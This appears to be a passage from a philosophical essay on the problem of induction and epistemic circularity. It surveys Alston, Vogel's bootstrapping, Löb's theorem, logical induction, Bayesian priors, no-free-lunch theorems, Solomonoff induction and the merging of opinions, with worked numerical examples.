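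Donald Williams tried in 1947 to escape the dilemma with mathematics alone. At least 95% of samples of 100 marbles from a huge bag come within ten percentage points of the bag's proportion of red marbles, whatever that proportion is. So if we draw 100 marbles and 70 are red, Williams would conclude that the bag is probably about 70% red, but this doesn't follow. Suppose we know that our bag is one of a million, and that one of these is 70% red and the rest are half red. A sample with exactly 70 red marbles is about 3,700 times more likely to come from the 70% red bag than from any given half-red one. But there are 999,999 half-red bags, so the odds are still about 270 to 1 that ours is one of them, and our sample almost certainly doesn't match its bag even though most samples do. To reason from a sample to a bag, we need some view of how likely different bags are before we draw, and the mathematics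 of sampling doesn't provide one.

P. F. Strawson thought that the demand for a justification of induction was confused. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he argued in 1952 that treating many and varied favourable cases as strong evidence is part of what "rational" means when we reason from experience. He allowed that whether induction will keep working is a different question, about what the universe is like. But most people who worry about induction want an answer to that question, and Strawson's only support for one was induction's past success.

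### Circular premises and circular rules

Richard Braithwaite argued in 1953 that appealing to past success need not be circular in a damaging way. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is one of its premises, and such an argument gives nobody a reason to believe anything. It is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of reasoning to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Max Black defended an argument of roughly this form:

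Most inductions from true premises have led to true conclusions so far. So most inductions from true premises lead to true conclusions.

The premise is only about the past, and a person could accept it while doubting the conclusion. Inferring the conclusion from the premise is circular because that inference is itself an induction.

James Van Cleve and others defend such arguments by arguing that a person can gain justified beliefs by using a reliable rule without first having any view about whether it is reliable. If so, she can use induction to learn something new about induction. Another defence is that a fundamental rule has nothing more basic to support it. This is true even of deduction. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a Tortoise accepts that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but won't accept *q*. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if both of those things are true then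 *q* is true. The Tortoise still won't accept *q*, and adding more premises of the same kind doesn't help, because he will agree with any statement of the rule but won't use it.

The usual objection is that foolish rules can support themselves in the same way. A *counter-inductivist* expects that what has usually happened will not happen next time. His predictions nearly always fail. When we point this out, he replies that since counter-induction has nearly always failed, it will probably succeed next time. His argument is rule-circular, like Black's, and its premise is true.

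David Papineau accepts that the parallel argument exists but denies that it matters. He says the inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". It can't persuade a sceptic or a counter-inductivist, but we can use it to check whether our beliefs are consistent with one another. This is a real check because induction could have failed it. If most inductions had led to false conclusions, an inductivist would have had to conclude that her method was unreliable.

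The counter-inductivist's rule could have failed its own check too. If his predictions had usually come true, he would have had to expect them to start failing. So both rules have passed, but his passed only because it has been wrong about nearly everything. Most of us think this settles the matter against it. The Internet Encyclopedia defends the principle that a way of reasoning is "innocent until proven guilty", and finds counter-induction guilty because of its record. That verdict seems correct, but it treats past failure as a sign of future failure, which the counter-inductivist denies.

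### Examining a mind with that mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, takes up the problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Like Russell, he begins with the sunrise, but he follows the questions back to Occam's razor, the principle of using the simplest theory that fits the facts. He then imagines someone saying that science is based on faith and so can't criticise anyone else's beliefs. Yudkowsky finds this a suspicious way to argue, but he concedes there is a real problem behind it, the one Sextus raised about stopping at an assumption.

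He refuses to name any assumption that is beyond question. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question, and asks how well his brain works in practice and on which problems. It evolved for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, so he has specific reasons to doubt it. But natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that reasoned as the counter-inductivist does. He has to examine his brain using that same brain, and he asks what else he could use. Even trusting a computer program instead would be his own decision. He contrasts this approach with saying that an assumption must be accepted without further examination.

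If someone keeps asking Yudkowsky why he believes something, his answers eventually become circular. He predicts that the future will resemble the past, on the simplest and most stable level he can identify, because this rule has usually worked. Assuming the universe is simple, he can see why the rule works. If his observations are correct, he can also see how his brain might have evolved to observe the universe fairly accurately.

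Yudkowsky denies that this makes circular arguments acceptable in general. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If people could learn facts by believing such a sheet, they could discover the mass of a helium atom without observing anything. Yudkowsky says that this would create information from nothing, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. The sheet could be right only by coincidence, whereas he can give a plausible account of how evolved brains came to be right about some things.

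Yudkowsky applies the same test to arguments like Bob's from the Bible. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else, he would take its claim about its own origin seriously. Bob's position is weak because anything that casts doubt on the Bible also casts doubt on its claim to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky accepts the same condition for induction. If the future stopped resembling the past and he somehow survived, he would have to start questioning induction.

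In a later essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky explains that these views come from trying to work out how to build an AI that rewrites its own code. When such a system evaluates a change to the part of itself that performs induction, it has to use induction to predict what the change would do. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who wouldn't want the system to delete that part shouldn't call induction unjustifiable. That doesn't follow, because Hume thought that no argument supports induction but still expected bread to nourish him, and he could consistently have wanted the machine to keep using induction too.

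Yudkowsky also thinks we may use induction to answer "Does induction work?", but that "because it works" doesn't answer "*Why* does induction work?" He doesn't think a mind deserves trust just because its beliefs about itself are consistent, since an imaginary map of a city and four copies of it will agree with one another as well as five accurate maps will.

Yudkowsky therefore needs to distinguish his loop from the sheet of paper, and he says he hasn't yet formalised the distinction. Braithwaite's terms supply part of it. The sheet is premise-circular, since the claim that everything on it is true already includes the claim about helium. Yudkowsky's loop is rule-circular, and it uses observations that might have turned out differently. But the counter-inductivist's loop is also rule-circular and uses observations too. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who defend their rule by saying, "Because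 it's never worked for us before!" He can correctly object that nothing explains how their rule could have come to be accurate, but his own explanation relies on biology that we learned by induction.

Yudkowsky would reply that he isn't trying to persuade a neutral judge. He says that no argument can be explained to a rock, and that he aims to get as close to the truth as he can with the mind he has. This is hard to fault as advice about how to think, but it fits less well with his claim that everything needs justification without exception. His loop has the same form as the counter-inductivist's, and he presumably thinks that only one of them justifies anything, so something other than the loop has to make the difference. Goldman would say the difference is that induction is reliable, and Wright would say it is that we have a right to rely on induction until there is sufficient reason to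 doubt it.

Richard Fumerton rejects all such loops. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes him as writing that "you cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception", and he holds the same of memory and induction. He is criticizing reliabilism, which seems to permit all three.

### Checking eyesight by looking

William Alston thought arguments of this kind could justify their conclusions. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he considers how we might establish that perception is reliable by checking its track record. For example, someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a second person looks and confirms it. After many such checks, we find 97% of the beliefs were true and conclude that perception is generally reliable.

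This conclusion isn't among the premises, but the people checking relied on their eyes to establish them. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Pointing out that perception enables us to predict and control events wouldn't help either, because we have to look to see whether the predictions came true. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*: an argument that a source is reliable doesn't include that claim among its premises, but people can establish the premises only by relying on the source.

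He then asks why that should prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. Suppose, as Huemer believes, that seeming to see a goldfinch is enough to justify a person in believing that there is one, unless she has a reason for doubt. She can then be justified in believing every premise without a justified view about perception in general. When she counts up the successes, she becomes justified in believing the conclusion. In practice she was already assuming that her eyes were reliable, but Alston points out that she didn't have to be *justified* in assuming it.

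Alston grants that the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts his senses, because that person would doubt the premises too. He thinks it can still help someone who trusts her senses but wonders whether she has any good reason to.

He later became less satisfied with this result. It shows that if perception is reliable, we can use its record to show that it is, but he noticed that the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. We wanted to know which sources to trust, and he said that this answer gives us "a stone instead of bread". Thomas Reid had made a similar complaint in the eighteenth century, that using reason to show that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest to find out if he is.

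### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 makes the problem look worse. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge. She believes whatever it indicates, although she knows nothing about its reliability. She decides to test the gauge as follows.

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Because it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and notes that on this occasion the gauge is right.
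4. She does the same on many other days, with other readings.
5. She concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Her eyes, the gauge and induction are all reliable, so a reliabilist apparently has to say that she now knows the gauge is reliable. But she has never checked the tank in any other way. Vogel calls this procedure *bootstrapping* and thinks a theory of knowledge that allows it must be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that Roxanne's failure, unlike the one in the case of Alston's doubter, isn't a failure to persuade, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

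Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can give a person knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable, not just for reliabilism. Huemer's view seems to be one of these theories. Anna could remember having coffee on Monday, conclude that she did have coffee on Monday, and count this as a success for her memory. If she did the same for every other day she remembers, her memory would have a perfect record without her ever checking a diary. Cohen calls this *easy knowledge*.

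The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, restarts the regress of reasons. They could find out that the source is reliable only by using it or another source, whose reliability they would also have to know first. Coherentists can say that Anna comes to know about her coffee and her memory at the same moment, when her beliefs fit together well enough. Van Cleve replies that she could reach that moment by the same steps, so her knowledge is just as easy to get.

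Peter Kung and Masahiro Yamada offer a less drastic diagnosis, which faults the induction rather than basic beliefs. Roxanne may know on each occasion that the tank is full, but she goes wrong at the fifth step, when she generalises from a sample that couldn't have contained a failure. The physicist Arthur Eddington described a man who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Even if he is right about every fish in his catch, the catch doesn't support his conclusion.

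Suppose Roxanne checks the tank with a dipstick. A working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one agrees 20% of the time. Four agreements in a row are then about 500 times more likely if the gauge works than if it is broken. With her original method, she is certain to record an agreement whether or not the gauge works, so even a thousand agreements are no evidence about whether it works.

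This seems right about the fifth step, but the third is also suspicious, and it involves no induction. If Roxanne learns from the gauge that the tank is full, she can deduce that the gauge is right this time. Wright's treatment of the painted mules suggests a reply. Suppose that before looking she should have been 90% confident that the gauge would be right, whatever it read. Once she sees "full", she should be 90% confident that the tank is full, and still 90% confident that the gauge is right. She has learned about the fuel but not about the gauge, so a foundationalist need not say that she has confirmed the gauge's reading without checking it independently. This leaves open what entitled her to be 90% confident before she looked.

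The track record of perception is better evidence than Roxanne's. The second person at the kitchen window might have seen a sparrow, and frequent disagreements of this kind would have been evidence that eyesight is erratic. The observers' agreement is therefore some evidence that it isn't. But it is no evidence against the hypothesis that we are in Vicki's situation, since everything Vicki seems to see and hear fits together just as well.

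Even a good record of this kind can't restore trust in a source once there is a particular reason to doubt it. After Anna learns what her sleeping pills do, she can't regain confidence in her memory by recalling how often it has been right, because she has reason to doubt those memories too. She needs to ask her husband or look for a dirty cup.

### What a formal system can't prove about itself

In mathematics, there is a precise limit on how far a system can prove its own reliability. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so definite that a computer could check any proof in it. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so a system that can do enough arithmetic can also prove things about its own proofs. We might hope for a system that confirms all its own results by proving, for every sentence *S*, that if *S* is provable in the system, then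 *S* is true.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent system of this kind. His theorem is that

if the system proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*", it also proves *S*.

The system endorses its proofs of a sentence *S* when it proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*". It can do this only if it already proves *S*. If it did this for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

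1. By Gödel's methods, we can construct a sentence *L* that the system proves to be equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S*".
2. Suppose that *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *S*" is provable as well. So is "*L* is provable", because checking a proof is a mechanical matter that the system can reproduce. From these two, *S* is provable.
3. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 2 for itself. With our assumption, it gets from "*S* is provable" to *S*. So it proves "if *L* is provable, then *S*".
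4. That sentence is equivalent to *L*, so the system proves *L*. It therefore also proves that *L* is provable, and from step 3 it proves *S*.

A formal system's proof of its own reliability would have given us little reason to trust it anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including those stating that whatever it proves is true. In Reid's example, honest men and liars both claim to be honest, but among these formal systems only the inconsistent ones prove that everything they prove is true.

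Löb's theorem doesn't directly show that people can't reasonably trust their own minds. It is about what follows from a fixed set of axioms. Anna's beliefs don't include everything that follows from them, some of them probably contradict others, and she revises them in response to what she sees. This would be true even if a computer could simulate her brain perfectly. Trusting her memory also requires much less than the theorem rules out. She only has to think that most of what she remembers is true, and it would be foolish to think that all of it is. She supports her trust in her memory with evidence that makes it probable that most of it is true, while the theorem is only about proof.

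Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Logical Induction* that mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well despite Gödel's results, and describe an algorithm that can do something similar. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them as a slow, separate process supplies proved theorems.

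"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit. Roughly, this means no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

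This requirement leads a logical inductor to trust its later judgements. Suppose it regularly priced shares at 50 cents when it was predictable that it would later price them at 90. A trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying early and selling late, so the inductor's present prices must come to match the prices it expects to set in future. It also learns to treat its later opinion as better informed than its present one. Conditional on its later giving a sentence a probability above 0.9, it already gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.9, and any shortfall shrinks towards zero as time passes.

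Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of self-trust, because the inductor only expects its later judgements to be better than its present ones and never proves that they will be true. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is very inefficient and that many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

A logical inductor's trust in itself is better founded than Roxanne's trust in her gauge. The theorems it learns from don't depend on its own opinions, so a trader can profit from its mistakes. But the inductor doesn't test the process that supplies the theorems. If that process used false but consistent axioms, the inductor would still learn to trust its later judgements, which would get better at predicting what follows from those axioms.

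## Prior probabilities: what must be assumed before evidence counts

Hume could find no argument that leads from past loaves of bread to the next one. Probability theory does offer an exact rule for learning from evidence, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In terms of odds, *Bayes' rule* is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Anna no longer trusts her memory because of her sleeping pills, and she finds a dirty cup in the sink. A dirty cup is four times as likely if she had coffee this morning as if she didn't. If she put the odds on coffee at 1 to 1 before she saw the cup, they are now 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If she put them at 1 to 10,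 because she has been trying to give up coffee, they are now 4 to 10, a probability of about 0.29.

Bayes' rule determines how much the cup should change her odds, but not what odds she should have started with. She may have got those odds from earlier evidence, but to do that she needed still older odds. The probability someone gives a claim before taking a particular body of evidence into account is called a *prior probability*, or prior. Bayes' rule can't be used without a prior, so it can't supply the first one.

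### Two people and an urn

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines drawing three red balls and six white balls from an urn. He asks how probable it is that the next ball will be red.

Ruth thinks that whoever filled the urn picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and gave every ball that chance of being red. She doesn't know the number, but she can learn about it from the draws. For example, her nine balls are 27 times as likely if the chance of red is 1/4 as if it is 3/4, so she multiplies the odds between those two values by 27. When she does this for every possible value and averages the results, she gets the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Laplace derived. After *s* red balls in *n* draws, the probability that the next is red is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 4/11.

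Tom is sure that the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, so he can't learn anything about its original contents from the draws. He can only learn what is left. Seven of the remaining eleven balls are red, so his answer is 7/11.

Neither has made a mistake in applying Bayes' rule. Both gave the first ball a probability of 1/2 of being red. But Ruth thought that the first two balls would both be red with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.33, while Tom's figure was 1/2 × 9/19, or about 0.24. Each red ball is therefore a reason for Ruth to expect more red balls and for Tom to expect fewer. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, so it determines how a person will respond to whatever she sees.

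Tom's prior is *anti-inductive* because he is certain about the urn's contents. Drawing without replacement does not by itself explain how he differs from Ruth. Zabell (1989) describes how the philosopher C. D. Broad reworked Laplace's analysis in 1918 for a finite urn without replacement. If every possible number of red balls is equally likely at the start, the answer is still (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

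Some priors make past sunrises count as evidence against future ones. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is certain that the sun rises only when a slip of paper, drawn each day from a barrel without replacement, says "Yes". If the barrel started with 10,000 "Yes" slips and 10,000 "No" slips, and the sun has risen on each of the first 9,000 days, she should think it has only one chance in eleven of rising tomorrow. Yudkowsky concedes that Bayes' rule does not by itself solve the problem of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* also points out that seeing a hundred black ravens can make it more or less probable that the next one will be black, depending on the prior.

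If the sun rises tomorrow, Bayes' rule raises the probability of two claims by exactly the same factor: that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days, and that it will rise tomorrow and then never again. Both claims entail tomorrow's sunrise, so both become more probable, provided each had some probability to begin with and the sunrise wasn't already certain. The online essay *Justifying Induction* uses the first claim to argue that Bayes' rule favours general laws, and one of its readers raised the second as an objection.

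### Why every learner needs a bias

We might try to avoid priors by relying on data alone. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, concern what happens if we do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them using bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose we have tasted six kinds, didn't like any of them, and have to predict whether the other two are tasty. A learner that expects the pattern to continue predicts that neither is, and one that expects it to reverse predicts that both are.

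| The truth about the two untasted kinds | Correct predictions by the learner that says "neither" | Correct predictions by the learner that says "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average, if all four are equally likely | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of predicting also gets one of the two right on average. The same is true with more kinds of oatmeal, or with anything else with two possible labels. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, every learner labels half of them correctly on average.

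Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Researchers often use cross-validation, which means choosing the method that does best on data they have held back. By Wolpert's argument, they have no more justification for this than for choosing the method that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has not justified giving every labelling the same probability. That assumption implies that the examples we have seen, however many, give us no information about the rest, so it is less neutral than it looks. It amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which is why all algorithms then do equally well on average.

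For any rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. So a learner has to favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. Computer scientists call this preference its *inductive bias*. The learner does well when the patterns it favours are the ones that occur. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the actual probabilities of the things it might have to learn.

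*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that if the world had no structure for learners to exploit, general intelligence would be futile, which contradicts our experience. That does contradict our experience, but our experience covers only cases we have already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who don't try to show that the world in general has such structure, point out that many standard methods need both data and a model, meaning a range of patterns the user is willing to consider. Mathematicians can prove that, relative to a given model, cross-validation does well and its opposite doesn't. The user still has to choose the model, and she will base that choice on what she knows about the subject.

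### Spreading belief evenly

*Objective Bayesians* think reason strongly limits which priors are acceptable. Many accept the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give two possibilities the same probability if our evidence doesn't favour either. If we know only that a die has six similar faces, we should give each face a probability of 1/6.

The principle can give conflicting probabilities when there is more than one way to list the possibilities, a problem known as *Bertrand's paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version. We know only that the side of a square is between 1 and 4 cm long. If we are indifferent among lengths, the probability that the side is under 2 cm is 1/3. But the area must be between 1 and 16 square cm, and the side is under 2 cm exactly when the area is under 4 square cm. If we are indifferent among areas, the probability is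 3/15, or 1/5.

Roger White defends the principle by arguing that we applied it to a mistaken judgement about our evidence. Our evidence can't be neutral both among lengths and among areas, since those two judgements conflict before anyone mentions probability. But he doesn't say which judgement to give up. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes proposed a way to get an answer by choosing a prior that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. Every doubling then has the same probability. The length doubles twice between 1 and 4, and the first doubling takes it to 2. The area doubles four times between 1 and 16, and the first two doublings take it to 4. The probability is 1/2 either way. But this prior doesn't follow from ignorance alone. If a machine cut the square after choosing a length at random, the right answer would be 1/3.

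The urn raises a similar problem. If we treat every possible number of red balls as equally likely, we get Ruth's answer of 4/11. But if we treat every possible sequence of colours as equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red stays at 1/2 whatever we have drawn. So under the principle of indifference, whether we learn from experience depends on how we list the possibilities.

Even Ruth's version has odd results. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it makes a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many processes almost never succeed and there is nothing special about 0.3456. *Bayesian Programming* repeats an old joke against Laplace, in which a boy who has survived 14 years has a 15/16 chance of surviving another, while his 75-year-old grandfather has a 76/77 chance. The usual reply, which is a good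 one, is that we know more about human life than those two ages. But we nearly always know more than the rule uses. Norton draws the stronger conclusion that we aren't entitled to any probabilities by default, and should use them only where facts about the case support them.

Jaynes extended the principle of indifference to cases where we know something. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is largest when they are all equal. Under his *principle of maximum entropy*, we choose the prior with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. If we know only that a die's average score is 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5, the method gives probabilities that rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six.

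We still have to decide what the probabilities are spread over. A comment on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on an arbitrary choice of variable, so maximising entropy doesn't solve the problem of the square. Induction works if we maximise entropy over the number of red balls in the urn. It fails if we maximise over sequences of colours, because every sequence is then equally probable and the colours already drawn don't change the probability of the next one. One contributor to the discussion of *Justifying Induction* is therefore too general in saying that induction works whenever we start from a maximum entropy prior.

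### Preferring what is simple

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that simpler patterns should have higher priors, and he used computer programs to make "simpler" precise. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains the idea with strings of zeros and ones. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string is roughly the probability that a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, will produce output beginning with that string when it is fed random bits. A particular program *n* bits long has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of turning up. So if it takes 20 bits to print zeros forever and 30 bits to print ten zeros followed by ones, the first program starts out 1,024 times as probable as the second, and after ten zeros we should strongly expect another.

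But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, printing ten zeros and then switching to ones is a basic operation, and printing only zeros takes a longer program. Someone who uses that machine will expect a one after ten zeros. Neth sees no principled reason to prefer the natural machine, so we can't use the Solomonoff prior to decide whether to expect a zero or a one.

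Defenders of the prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as data come in. Any universal machine can simulate any other if given an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, changing machines lowers a pattern's prior by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, and enough evidence will make up for that. However, there is no limit on how long the interpreter may need to be, so some machines have a bias that no data we could collect would overcome.

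The choice of machine can do even more damage when a reasoner acts on its predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior, which makes an agent expect disaster if it departs from some fixed way of behaving. The agent therefore never departs, and never gets the evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter suggest allowing only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but admit that we would then have to choose the reference machine.

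Recent papers have not found a way to avoid choosing a universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all universal machines yields only priors that we could already get from a single machine, so choosing the weights for the average is another way of choosing a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", meaning an option people settle on because they expect others to. That would make results easier to compare, but agreement wouldn't make the hypotheses that count as simple on that machine more likely to be true.

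Even if everyone used the same machine, no program could compute the Solomonoff prior. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument that explains why. Suppose a program that predicts bits would eventually learn every pattern a computer can generate. We could run it at each step and write down whichever bit it gave a probability of at most 1/2. A computer could generate the resulting sequence by the same procedure, yet the program would never learn it. So no program can learn every computable pattern.

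People and computers can use computable approximations to the prior instead. But Neth shows that different approximations don't always converge, however much data they get. So the reply that enough data removes the effect of the choice of machine works for ideal reasoners, which nobody can build, but may fail for real ones.

### Any coherent starting point

*Subjective Bayesians* allow any prior, provided that the person's probabilities are coherent, which means at least that they obey the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended this requirement with an argument about bets. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.75 and no rain a probability of 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $105 and is certain to get back exactly $100.

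Ruth and Tom both pass this test, and so does the woman who believes in the barrel of slips. Sterkenburg describes a "Bayesian establishment view", on which our conclusions from experience are justified only relative to a prior, and nothing can justify the prior absolutely. Colin Howson compares this with deductive logic, where we can work out what follows from our premises but have to find the premises ourselves. The comparison is fair, but we do criticise people for absurd premises. A subjective Bayesian can tell the woman that he doesn't share her prior, but he can't say there is anything wrong with it.

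Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, suggests judging priors by where they could lead. One of his examples is Abner Shimony's norm of open-mindedness, which requires that for each hypothesis under consideration, some possible evidence would raise its probability above 1/2. The woman with the barrel breaks this norm once anyone asks whether there is a barrel, because no number of sunrises would make her doubt it. Lin also thinks a person's probabilities ought to approach the truth as evidence accumulates, and he treats this as a basic requirement that doesn't need to be derived from anything else. This requirement excludes priors that can never reach the truth, but it doesn't limit how long they may take.

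### When evidence overcomes the prior

Subjective Bayesians often reply that people's priors matter little once enough evidence comes in. Suppose Maria thinks the odds on a hypothesis are even and Paul thinks they are 1 to 1,000, and they agree that each new observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Twenty such observations multiply the odds by about a million, which brings Maria's to about a million to one and Paul's to about a thousand to one. Her odds are still a thousand times his, but her probability is 0.999999 and his is 0.999, so they would disagree about very little. The influence of the starting point fades, much as the influence of Barbara's earliest ancestor did in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's chain.

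David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it with two people who have different priors about a coin's bias but agree on how likely each sequence of tosses is given each bias, and on which events have probability zero. As they watch the same tosses, their predictions about every future event will almost certainly become as close as we like. *Change My View?* (2026) connects the theorem with an "optimistic thesis" that rational people who get the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets the theorem more cautiously, as guaranteeing that both people will be *certain* that their opinions will merge in the long run. This leaves open whether they will merge, and how long it might take.

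The condition about probability zero matters because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. If Paul is completely certain that a coin is fair, his odds on its being biased are zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so he will still think the coin is fair after a thousand heads in a row. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that opinions generally can't merge if one person gives no probability to something that the other takes seriously. We can't simply forbid zeros, though. As Lin points out, a prior that spreads probability evenly over every possible bias, as Ruth's does, gives zero to each exact value. If Ruth tosses a fair coin for long enough, she will become nearly certain that its bias is very close to 1/2, but she will never give any probability to its being exactly 1/2.

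Even when no prior probability is zero, there may not be enough evidence. If each observation were only 1.01 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, Paul would need about 700 of them to reach even odds. With some priors, we also learn quickly about the next case but very slowly about a general law. Suppose there are a million ravens, and we start by treating every possible number of black ones as equally likely, as Broad did with his urn. After seeing a thousand ravens, all black, we should be 99.9% sure that the next one will be black, but only 0.1% sure that all million are.

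People can also disagree about what the evidence means, in which case following Bayes' rule on the same evidence can move them further apart. Suppose Maria and Paul each give a new drug a probability of 0.5 of working, and a journal reports that it does. Maria trusts the journal and thinks the report is four times as likely if the drug works. Paul thinks the journal's owners are trying to sell a bad drug, so he thinks the report is four times as likely if it doesn't. Her probability rises to 0.8 and his falls to 0.2. After a second report of the same kind, they are at 0.94 and 0.06.

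*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reviews proofs that Bayesians who interpret the evidence alike can't move apart in this way when only one question is at issue. For that to happen, some further question must be unsettled, such as whether the journal is honest. If Maria and Paul are both open to changing their minds about the journal's honesty, they could look at what it has said about drugs whose effects they both know. If they are certain, nothing they read in the journal will bring them together. In *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, Shaffer (2008) argues that even members of the same scientific community often differ in important beliefs, and that this undermines the use of convergence to defend subjective Bayesianism.

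### Faith in two things

Yudkowsky has claimed that "you only need faith in two things". One is that "induction works" has a prior probability that isn't "super-exponentially" tiny. The other is the mathematical claim that a single large ordinal is well-ordered. He thinks everything else worth believing follows from one or both.

The claim about induction sounds modest once we put numbers to it. Suppose someone is almost sure that events are like tosses of a fair coin, and gives a prior of only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, to a law that predicts every one of them. Each correct prediction doubles the law's odds, because the outcome had probability 1 under the law and 1/2 under coin-tossing. After 50 correct predictions the odds against the law are still about 10¹⁵ to 1. After 100 they are even, and after 120 they are about a million to one in its favour. With a prior of 1 in 2 to the power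 2¹⁰⁰, she would have needed 2¹⁰⁰ correct predictions to reach even odds, which would take about 40 million billion years at a million predictions a second.

An anti-inductive prior can be as bad as that. Suppose someone inverts Laplace's rule and, after *n* sunrises in a row, gives the next one a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). He gives two sunrises a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, three sunrises 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, and so on. For 120 sunrises this comes to less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰, and it shrinks faster than any fixed rate of halving. No number of sunrises will change his mind, because he gives the law that the sun always rises a probability of zero. If he instead gave it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, he would think it the more likely view after only 28 sunrises.

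Sterkenburg states a general theorem that supports Yudkowsky here. We can measure the error of predictions in bits, so that giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens adds one bit and giving it 1/1,024 adds ten. If a person starts by giving some method of prediction a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, then whatever happens, her total error will never exceed that method's by more than 100 bits. If the method always predicts what happens with certainty, its total error is zero, so she can give what happens a probability of 1/1,024 or less at most ten times.

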